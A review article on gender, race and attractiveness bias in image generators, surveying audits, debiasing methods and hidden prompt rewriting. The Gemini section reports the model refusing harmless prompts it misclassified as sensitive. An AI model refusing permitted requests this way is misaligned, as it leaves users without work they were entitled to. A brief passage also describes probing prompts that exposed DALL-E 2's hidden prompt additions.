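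Alvero and colleagues had 550 American adults rate 1,374 generated faces and photographs of real people for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Images from all 23 generators with at least ten rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points. Software trained on people's judgements of attractiveness scored the whole collection, and on both main measures, images from 24 of the 27 generators scored higher than the photographs.

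The software and the human raters gave different results for newer models. The software's attractiveness scores for OpenAI's faces moved closer to those for the photographs between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2, as did its scores for Midjourney's faces over three versions. The human raters saw little change for OpenAI and a growing gap for Midjourney, from 0.97 points to 1.62. The software's scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61, so the human ratings are the better guide to whether viewers find the faces attractive.

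The software also scored faces from prompts for White people above those from prompts for Black people in every generator. To check whether it scores White faces higher in general, Alvero and colleagues ran it on real photographs. The gap in the photographs was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations on the two main measures, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for generated faces. A constant bias toward White faces can't explain the larger gap. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out that the software responds more strongly to the same polish on a White face than on a Black one.

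A further experiment had 570 adults assess job applicants to test whether such faces affect how people judge others. Participants who saw eight profiles with AI-generated faces chose to interview 72.5% of a shared set of real candidates, compared with 77.4% for those who saw ordinary photographs instead. The generated faces were among the most attractive in the collection (average rating 5.75), so a generator's typical output may have a weaker effect or none.

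### What "a person" looks like

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* covers 3,200 images generated by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, known as Nano Banana. The prompts specified nothing about the person, and each ended with "photorealistic". The skin tones below are averages on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Nano Banana | Skin tone, GPT Image 1.5 | Skin tone, Nano Banana |
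|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% | | |

Both generators were given the same prompts, and the same software, DeepFace, labelled their images, so the opposite defaults must come mostly from the generators. Prompt wording had a large effect on GPT Image 1.5 and a much smaller one on Nano Banana.

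DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the people White, with little difference between the generators. It labelled none of Nano Banana's 1,600 people Black or Asian. The skin measurements only partly fit these labels. For "a person", 71% of Nano Banana's images matched Fitzpatrick type III or darker. These could be tanned White women wearing make-up, or DeepFace could have mislabelled some of them. DeepFace also labelled 38 of GPT Image 1.5's people Black, although only about four matched any of the three darkest skin types. White people clearly dominate the images, but human annotators need to check the exact percentage.

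The paper also reports that women had darker skin than men in both generators, and suggests that make-up partly explains this. For GPT Image 1.5, the averages by prompt give little support to the reported difference in skin tone. The prompt "someone" produced the most women and the lightest average skin tone, while "an individual" produced 92% men and the darkest average.

Image generators differ in which gender they produce by default. Naik and Nushi found opposite defaults in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2023. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found that two newer open models, SANA and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, also lean in opposite directions. Race varies too, and only about half of the neutral faces in that study were White. The claim that "image generators default to white men" is therefore true of only some models.

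### What OpenAI has published about its own models

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o's built-in image generator with its predecessor, DALL-E 3. OpenAI used prompts that did not specify demographics, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", generated 20 images for each prompt and labelled the images automatically.

| Prompts for one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
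| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that produced both women and men | 35% | 46% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

The newer generator was more varied on every measure that OpenAI used to compare them, but gender variety improved only slightly. More than half of the prompts still produced the same gender all 20 times. If every prompt had the same 79% chance of producing a man, fewer than 1% of prompts would do that. The overall figure of 79% men must therefore combine many prompts that nearly always produce men with some that nearly always produce women. Prompts for groups, such as "three construction workers", came closer to balance, with 56% men.

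OpenAI also tested for the opposite mistake, adding variety when the prompt implies specific demographics. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", 97% of the new generator's results matched the expected demographics, up from 92% for DALL-E 3.

In 2025 OpenAI said it planned to improve the balance in the coming months. Its later system cards don't show whether it did. The *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report how well the safety filters catch harmful images, but give no figures for gender or race.

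In the independent test of GPT Image 1.5, 97% of the people generated were White and 2% were Black, compared with 67% and 19% in OpenAI's own test of the earlier model. The newer model may be less diverse, but the tests differ. OpenAI's prompts included jobs, which may bring more variety than "a human being". OpenAI also seems to have tested through ChatGPT, where a language model can reword the request, while *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* sent its prompts directly to the image model's API. A proper comparison would need the same prompts, access route and classifier for both versions.

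### Newer versions are not reliably less biased

Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, half historically held mostly by men and half mostly by women. The last column below shows how far the share of women fell short of US workforce figures, averaged over the occupations.

| Model | Men | Average distance from 50% | Shortfall of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
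| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 |

SDXL was the worst of the four models on every measure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew fewer men than the oldest model and came closer to the workforce's gender balance, but its typical occupation was just as far from an even split. Much of the change was in jobs such as teaching and social work, where women became more common. Among pilots, the share of men rose from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models to 98%.

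The same version stands out in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, although that audit didn't measure gender or race. Vice and colleagues generated three images for each of 100 everyday objects with 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They combined the three general measures described earlier into one score:

score = −[ln(distribution) + ln(1 − hallucination) + ln(1 − miss rate)]

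A lower score means less bias. General-purpose models averaged −1.60, photorealistic models −1.59, art models −1.16 and anime models −1.15. Many of the art and anime models produced a particular style or set of characters regardless of the prompt, which their makers may well have intended.

Vice and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion improved over time, scoring −1.64 for version 1.4, −1.69 for version 2.1 and −1.77 for version 3.5 Large, where lower is better. But SDXL, released between the last two, scored −1.45, the worst of the four. It did poorly on variety because a few kinds of object dominated its images. The study used 300 images per model and gave no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The match with Gupta and Brown's ranking may also be a coincidence, since a model that produces a narrow range of objects doesn't necessarily produce a narrow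 range of people.

### Jobs, and a disagreement about nurses

Gupta and Brown found that men made up 57.6% of the people in generated images of the ten occupations held mostly by women. Hair stylists were 52% to 70% men, depending on the model. The results for nurses suggest that labelling errors inflated these figures.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium appears in both this audit and the one by Girrbach and colleagues. Gupta and Brown found that 58% of its nurses were women. Girrbach and colleagues found an average of 96% women in nursing jobs across five models, including this one. Even if the other four had drawn only women, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would have had to draw about 80% women for the average to reach 96%.

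The difference between the two audits' results is more likely due to how they labeled gender than to their different prompts and image sizes. Girrbach and colleagues cropped each person out of the picture, then used a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, to label the person's gender. The model was correct on 228 of 229 photographs. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace. When Lin and colleagues checked pictures of doctors, DeepFace identified far fewer women than CLIP did.

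If DeepFace labelled a quarter of women as men and made no mistakes about men, the true share of men in images of the ten occupations would be about 43%, not a majority. Gupta and Brown's check of 50 images found only two disagreements, which suggests the error rate is lower than that, but few of those 50 can have shown nurses or hair stylists. Their finding that men dominate the 20 occupations as a whole is much more secure, because men would still make up about 69% at the same error rate.

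Gupta and Brown also made 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 20 for each of five jobs. Their figures for each job average 70% men, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion models in the same jobs. They report the average as 68.5%, which isn't possible with 100 images. All the construction workers were men, and the figures for the other four jobs have margins of error of around 20 points.

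Girrbach and colleagues covered many more jobs and had US workforce figures for 365 of them. Each model exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of the jobs where most workers are men. The models differed on jobs where most workers are women, with Flux Schnell exaggerating the female majority in 63% of them and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in 41%. A one-percentage-point exaggeration counts the same as a 40-point one in these figures.

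Klassert and colleagues collected people's ratings of bias in images from five models and found that the ratings agreed only partly with the standard measures.

### Activities, places and objects

Most audits have looked at jobs, and Girrbach and colleagues' results suggest that jobs are an extreme case. They grouped their 3,217 prompts by subject and averaged the share of women in images from five models: two versions of Flux and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5.

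| Prompts | Groups with the most women | Groups with the fewest |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, cars 8% |
| Places | School 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, baseball 7% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Installers 0%, construction 1% |

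Most occupations produced only men. Objects were far more balanced, typically with around 40% women, so an audit limited to jobs would make these models look more lopsided than they are for the average prompt. Places leaned strongly towards men, and few settings other than schools, childcare and certain shops had a majority of women.

Images of housework followed gender stereotypes, with women in 68% of the images of laundry and 5% of those of outdoor work on the house. Women made up 41% of the people in images of job interviews but only 24% of the people in images generated from prompts about money, such as worrying about it.

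Not every result matches a human stereotype. People tend to associate the flute and the violin with women, and the models drew more women with those than with other instruments. But across musical instruments overall, they still drew more men than women. The models seem to have a general tendency to draw men in addition to these particular associations.

The prompts that produced more women were much the same across the five models, and the larger models were not noticeably less biased. This pattern may not hold for other systems, since all five models come from two families, and Nano Banana, made by another company, produced almost only women. Activities have no equivalent of workforce statistics to show whether the models exaggerate real differences in who does them, though Girrbach and colleagues suspect they do.

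### How the 2023 audits have held up

Four audits from 2023 shaped most of this research. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Bianchi and colleagues found that images generated from prompts about jobs and traits amplified existing gender and racial disparities, and that asking for the opposite of a stereotype had limited effect. Girrbach and colleagues also found that generators exaggerated the gender disparity in jobs held mostly by men, and Dai and colleagues' 2026 tests showed that requests for the opposite of a strong default still often fail.

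*Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues, found that women were underrepresented in images of most groups of occupations, compared with the US workforce. Gupta and Brown found the same in all four models they tested, though labelling errors may have exaggerated the gap they measured. Klassert and colleagues' comparison with German employment figures showed that the pattern isn't universal.

Cho and colleagues' *DALL-EVAL* found that the generators of the time had learned biases about both gender and skin tone. The skin-tone result is still relevant, since the share of very dark skin rounded to 0% for both models in OpenAI's 2025 test. Naik and Nushi's finding that two models can have opposite default genders has held up best. Their models differed by 36 percentage points, while Nano Banana and GPT Image 1.5 differ by 63 for "a person".

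### Hair colour and other words for appearance

None of these audits reports results for a prompt that specifies hair colour. The closest evidence is about things people wear. Girrbach and colleagues' prompts about jewellery produced 77% women, compared with about 40% for a typical object. Beauty salons, wig shops and jewellery shops were also among the few places in their prompts where at least one model drew mostly women.

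These prompts had the form "a person and a ring", which doesn't say that the person is wearing the ring. Li and colleagues' prompts described what a person was wearing, and the effect of that description on gender varied with the person's job. So the effect of "blond" may also vary with the job.

These findings, together with the many blond women in celebrity photographs, make it likely that "blond" leads most models to generate women more often. They don't show how large the effect is. It could easily be smaller than the effect of jewellery or underwear, which, unlike hair colour, are products marketed mainly to one gender. However, a model may have learned much of what "blond" means from captions that use the feminine noun "blonde", which could make the effect larger.

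Data may already exist on the reverse question of whether "woman" produces more blond hair than "man". Alvero and colleagues specified the sex in most of their prompts and used software to estimate, for every face, the attributes labelled in CelebA, which include blond hair. They used those estimates only to adjust their comparisons of attractiveness between racial groups. Counting blond women and blond men for each of the 27 generators would take little extra work, but it wouldn't give the share of women in images prompted with "a blond person".

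Measuring the share of women in images of "a blond person" requires generating new images. Nano Banana already draws almost only women for "a person", so getting the same result for "a blond person" would be almost no evidence about the effect of hair color. With GPT Image 1.5, the share of women could rise or fall when "blond" is added to the prompt.

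## Checking whether a correction worked

Developers and researchers try to weaken spurious correlations by changing how a model learns, how it generates an image, or what text it receives. They usually check whether a correction worked by counting, for example, how many more blond men appear for the same prompt. But a correction that improves this count can still make the pictures worse, cause the model to produce men when users ask for a blond woman, or replace a skew in gender with one in age.

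### Where corrections act

Nam and colleagues correct their generator of blond faces by combining rebalanced training with filtering. During training, the software picks each photograph with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its group, so blond men come up far more often than they do in CelebA. After training, a classifier labels the generated faces, and the software discards enough women to reach the target.

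Fair Diffusion needs no new training because it guides each image while the model is generating it. *FairT2I* expresses the idea as a formula:

p(x|y) = Σ p(x|z, y) · p(z|y)

Here y is the prompt, x is the image and z is an attribute such as gender. The sum runs over the attribute's possible values. Normally the model's associations determine p(z|y), the probability of each value given the prompt. A correction replaces these probabilities with chosen ones, draws a value at random from them for each image and steers the image towards that value. Fair Diffusion corresponds to giving every value the same probability.

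ITI-GEN uses reference pictures to learn additions to the prompt. These additions are lists of numbers rather than words, so they can represent features that are hard to describe.

*FairT2I* uses a language model to list the attributes a prompt leaves open and the values each could take. The software then draws a value and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

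AutoDebias, by Cai and colleagues, also starts with a list, but it retrains the image model. For a detail that appears too often, such as a bandana on a doctor, a vision-language model suggests alternatives, such as a surgical cap. A version of CLIP scores the generated images during training, which favours those that show the alternatives. Cai and colleagues designed this method for planted biases, not ordinary ones.

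### From 4% to 47% blond men

Nam and colleagues set a target of 50% men among blond faces and measured what each part of their correction contributed.

| Version of the generator | Men among blond faces |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.97% |
| Corrected with an unlabelled reference set | 27.04% |
| Corrected with labels, rebalanced training only | 18.23% |
| Corrected with labels, filtering only | 38.49% |
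| Corrected with labels, both parts | 47.11% |

The labelled version used 4,000 photographs with the target mix of men and women and a gender label on each. The unlabelled version used the same photographs without the labels. In that version, a classifier learned to tell these reference photographs from the rest of the data, and training favoured photographs that resembled the reference set. Nothing identified gender as the relevant attribute, which probably explains the weaker result.

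The classifier counted 47.11% men after the correction, but it also counted only 47.15% in a reference set that contained exactly 50%, so by this measure the correction hit its target almost exactly. With a target of 30%, the correction fell a little short, as the classifier counted 25.72% men, compared with 28.60% in the reference set for that target.

Filtering alone is wasteful. If 4 of every 100 blond faces show men, even a perfect filter has to discard 92 to leave an even split. Classifier errors also distort the result more when men are rare. A filter with the accuracy reported for the counting classifier (86% on blond men and 97% on blond women) would label about six of those 100 faces as men, but nearly three of them would be women. If the filter kept equal numbers of faces labeled as men and as women, only about 28% would actually be men. Starting from 18% men, the same filter would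 reach about 45%. This is probably why the two parts work so much better together.

Because this generator takes no written prompt, the experiment can't show whether a correction survives a change of wording.

### What to measure before and after

Suppose someone corrects the generator in the invented audit and then measures the following shares from 200 images per row.

| Measurement (invented data) | Before | After |
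|---|---|---|
| Women, for the wording used to build the correction | 90% | 51% |
| Women, for five other wordings about blond hair | 88% | 72% |
| Men, for "a man with blond hair" | 98% | 99% |
| Women, for "a woman with blond hair" | 99% | 86% |
| Women, for "a person with black hair" | 45% | 9% |
| People who look under 30, for the original wording | 63% | 75% |

Women still made up 72% on wordings that were not used in the correction, so reporting only the top row would make the correction look like a success. The developer should therefore set some wordings aside for testing before starting work. An adversarial search is an even harder test. Plitsis and colleagues used one to find a skew in a model that had been fine-tuned for balance.

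The result for black hair shows that this correction mostly made men more common regardless of hair color. The gap between blond and black hair fell only from 45 to 42 percentage points, so the association barely changed.

Explicit requests have become less reliable, since 14% of the images for "a woman with blond hair" no longer show a woman. For the person who typed that prompt, this is a worse fault than the original skew. The "before" column matters here too, because uncorrected models also get such requests wrong. Twenty people who rated images for *FairT2I* noticed a mild version of this problem. When GPT-4o chose the attributes for occupation prompts, the average diversity score rose from 2.79 to 3.92 out of 5, but the score for following the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79. Image quality stayed about the same.

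The language model used for a correction may also fail to account for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. As the language model in *FairT2I*, DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations. For nurses, the counts suggest that the correction left the gender skew largely unchanged, although the researchers say that it overcorrected towards women. At least 94% of the nurses resembled reference images of women after the correction, compared with at least 95% before it. Ethnicity did change, with "multiracial woman" rising from 10% to 49%. With GPT-4o, which never listed just one gender, at least 45% of the nurses resembled men.

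Image quality needs to be checked separately for each group. A common measure, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), compares numerical features of the generated images with those of a reference set, and lower is better. Nam and colleagues' correction lowered FID from 13.16 to 11.68. Half of the people in their reference set were men, so adding men lowers the score even if no face looks better. Better balance can't explain the whole drop, though, because rebalanced training alone scored 12.30 with 18% men, while filtering alone scored 12.91 with 38%. Comparing generated blond men with photographs of blond men, and women with women, would separate quality from balance.

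### Who labels the corrected images

Any labeller used to build a correction is a poor tool for checking it. For example, if a filter keeps only the blond men its classifier labels with high confidence, those men may all have beards, and the same classifier will still give the correction a perfect score.

Even independent labellers can disagree completely. Cai and colleagues compared AutoDebias with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method that edits the layers through which the prompt influences the image. They had three vision-language models count how often a planted gender or race still appeared after correction.

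| Planted detail still present | Qwen-2.5-VL | LLaMA-3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, after UCE | 55.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Gender, after AutoDebias | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Race, after UCE | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| Race, after AutoDebias | 6.7% | 20.0% | 43.3% |

A researcher using only LLaMA would conclude that UCE had removed the gender bias entirely, while one using only Gemini would conclude that it had no effect. Differences this large suggest that at least one model misread the images or the question, and only human labels can show which.

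Cai and colleagues treat a lower rate as better for every attribute. That is right for a planted fedora, which should almost never appear, but wrong for gender. If a correction reduces a planted gender to 8% of images and the rest show the other gender, it has replaced one strong skew with its opposite.

### Correcting one attribute shifts others

The share of young-looking faces in the invented table could rise without any change in how the model draws women or men. Suppose 60% of its blond women and 90% of its blond men look under 30. Reducing the share of women from 90% to 51% would then raise the share of young-looking faces from 63% to 75%.

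Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Connect*, present a tool that predicts such side effects before anyone corrects the model:

1. Generate 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual prompt, such as one that asks for a woman and one that asks for a man.
2. Have the VQA model MiniGPT-v2 label every image for each attribute of interest. For occupations there are eight, including age, ethnicity, clothing and emotion.
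3. Use a chi-square test to check whether a second attribute, such as age, differs between the women and the men. Keep only the pairs of attributes with a p-value below 0.0001.
4. Pool the counterfactual images in equal numbers, which imitates a perfect correction of gender, and see whether age has moved towards or away from its target.

The result is a score called intersectional sensitivity:

sensitivity = W(before, target) − W(after, target)

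W is the Wasserstein distance, the least "moving" needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much moves and how far. With two neighbouring categories and a target of equal shares, it is the gap between either category's share and 50%. In the invented example, that gap grows from 0.13 to 0.25, so the sensitivity is −0.12. The negative sign means that correcting gender made age more skewed. Categories of attributes such as ethnicity have no natural order, so the distances between them are somewhat arbitrary.

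Varying athletes' ethnicity made their gender less varied (−0.198), because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. Some side effects are welcome, though. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew informally dressed librarians as happy and formally dressed ones as serious, so varying their clothes also made their expressions more varied (+0.115).

Shukla and colleagues used ITI-GEN to correct eight attributes, one at a time, in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of 26 occupations. The targeted attribute usually improved, but other attributes got worse in over 29.4% of cases. The tool's predictions had an average correlation of 0.696 with the changes that followed a correction. The correlations for single occupations ranged from 0.399 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses, but they are based on few pairs of attributes. The figure for pharmacists comes from 12 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of about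 −0.2 to 0.8, and the figure for nurses comes from only five.

Labelling errors add more uncertainty. When Shukla and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong at random, the sensitivity scores changed by 17.3%. MiniGPT-v2's real error rate is higher, at 18% according to Chinchure and colleagues. The tool is a reasonable way to decide which attributes to watch, but the developer still has to measure them after the correction.

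### Hidden instructions, from DALL-E 2 to Gemini

Companies have mostly corrected their services by changing the prompt. In 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would show more diverse people when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified neither race nor gender. OpenAI said only that it applied the technique "at the system level". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The ratio alone doesn't show how often users said this, because it fits a rise from 1% to 12% as well as one from 8% to 96%.

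Outsiders used unfinished prompts to investigate what the service was doing. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign with the word "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". According to the news report in the AI Incident Database, the service had probably added a word to the end of the prompt without telling the user, and the image model wrote it on the sign.

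For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote the whole prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that people in early test images were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned the rewriting to describe people more diversely. It also says that rewriting could change the meaning of a request, add people to a scene or give human features to things that aren't human. Describing one person could also affect how another looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist next to him tended to look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African had no such effect.

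The rewriting seems to have done little to increase racial diversity, since DALL-E 3 still drew mostly White people in OpenAI's 2025 comparison. However, the company may have changed the instructions by then.

Google's attempt at a correction failed publicly in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app gained the ability to generate images of people. Gizmodo (2024) described outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to generate white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

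Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also begun to misclassify harmless prompts as sensitive and refuse them. Testing only neutral prompts such as "someone walking a dog" would have missed both faults. Finding them requires prompts whose historical setting determines who should appear, and explicit requests such as Raghavan's example, "a white veterinarian with a dog".

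### The cost in factual accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far diversity instructions distort historical scenes. The researchers collected 756 cases, each a group of participants in a real event, and had GPT-4o use Wikipedia passages to record which races or genders took part. Two people checked a sample and found about 93% of the records correct. The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw each group, with and without an instruction such as "from diverse racial groups", and labelled the faces with FairFace.

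The accuracy below is the share of seven racial categories that an image correctly included or left out.

| Instructions to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy | Racial groups beyond the historical number |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

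The instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. With Stable Diffusion, the same wording lowered it by about five. The images contained too many groups even without the instruction, though some of these may be FairFace errors, since a single mislabelled face in a crowd is enough to add a group. The gender results are harder to use because all four scores for this instruction are identical for the two image models, which looks like a copying error.

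Having a language model reason about the history first recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and looking up facts produced higher accuracy than giving no instruction. The lookup had an advantage because it used Wikipedia, which was also the source of the answer key. Even so, the results suggest that much of the loss came from applying one instruction to every prompt regardless of its subject.

OpenAI's later results also suggest that variety and accuracy need not conflict. Between DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, the share of neutral single-person prompts that produced more than one race in 20 tries rose from 52% to 85%, and the score on prompts with historically fixed demographics also improved.

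In April 2026 OpenAI added a "thinking mode" to ChatGPT Images 2.0 that can search the web and plan a picture before generating it. This resembles the remedy Wan and colleagues tested and could prevent errors like Gemini's, but the system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report any test of whether it does.

### Is added diversity a bias of its own?

If a user types "a firefighter" and gets a woman because of a hidden instruction, the image has an unstated attribute, just as it does when the user gets a man because of the training data. The hidden instruction may be harder to accept because the company added it on purpose and the user can't see it. A practical objection is that rewriting prompts leaves the model's associations in place. Baum and Villasenor (2024) doubt that the approach will be enough, and raise the alternative of making the training data more diverse.

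The usual reply is that a photograph of a firefighter has to show somebody. Removing the instruction brings back whatever default the model learned rather than producing a neutral picture. Raghavan argues that Gemini has users worldwide and that people who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. OpenAI also wants its models to reflect a range of possibilities instead of always showing the most common group, but says that no single balance is correct. It hopes eventually to adapt the default to the user's location. That would answer the complaint that one company sets a standard for everyone, but it could also reproduce each country's imbalances.

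The two sides of the argument over Gemini disagree less than it seemed. Raghavan accepts that explicit requests and historical settings should override any general push for variety. OpenAI goes further and says its model should follow an explicit request even when the result is historically inaccurate, so someone who asks for a Black Viking should get one. The remaining dispute is about prompts that leave the attribute open, where every option favours some distribution. The objection to imposed diversity is strong against instructions that are secret or ignore the context, but much weaker against variety itself, because a model that draws only women for "a blond person" also imposes an attribute the user didn't specify.

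Some of the conflict arises because services return one picture at a time. A service could show users the rewritten prompt, let them set their own defaults, or offer several different people for one request. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can already generate several images from one prompt in its thinking mode, so someone who asks for a blond person could choose between a man and a woman if the set includes both.
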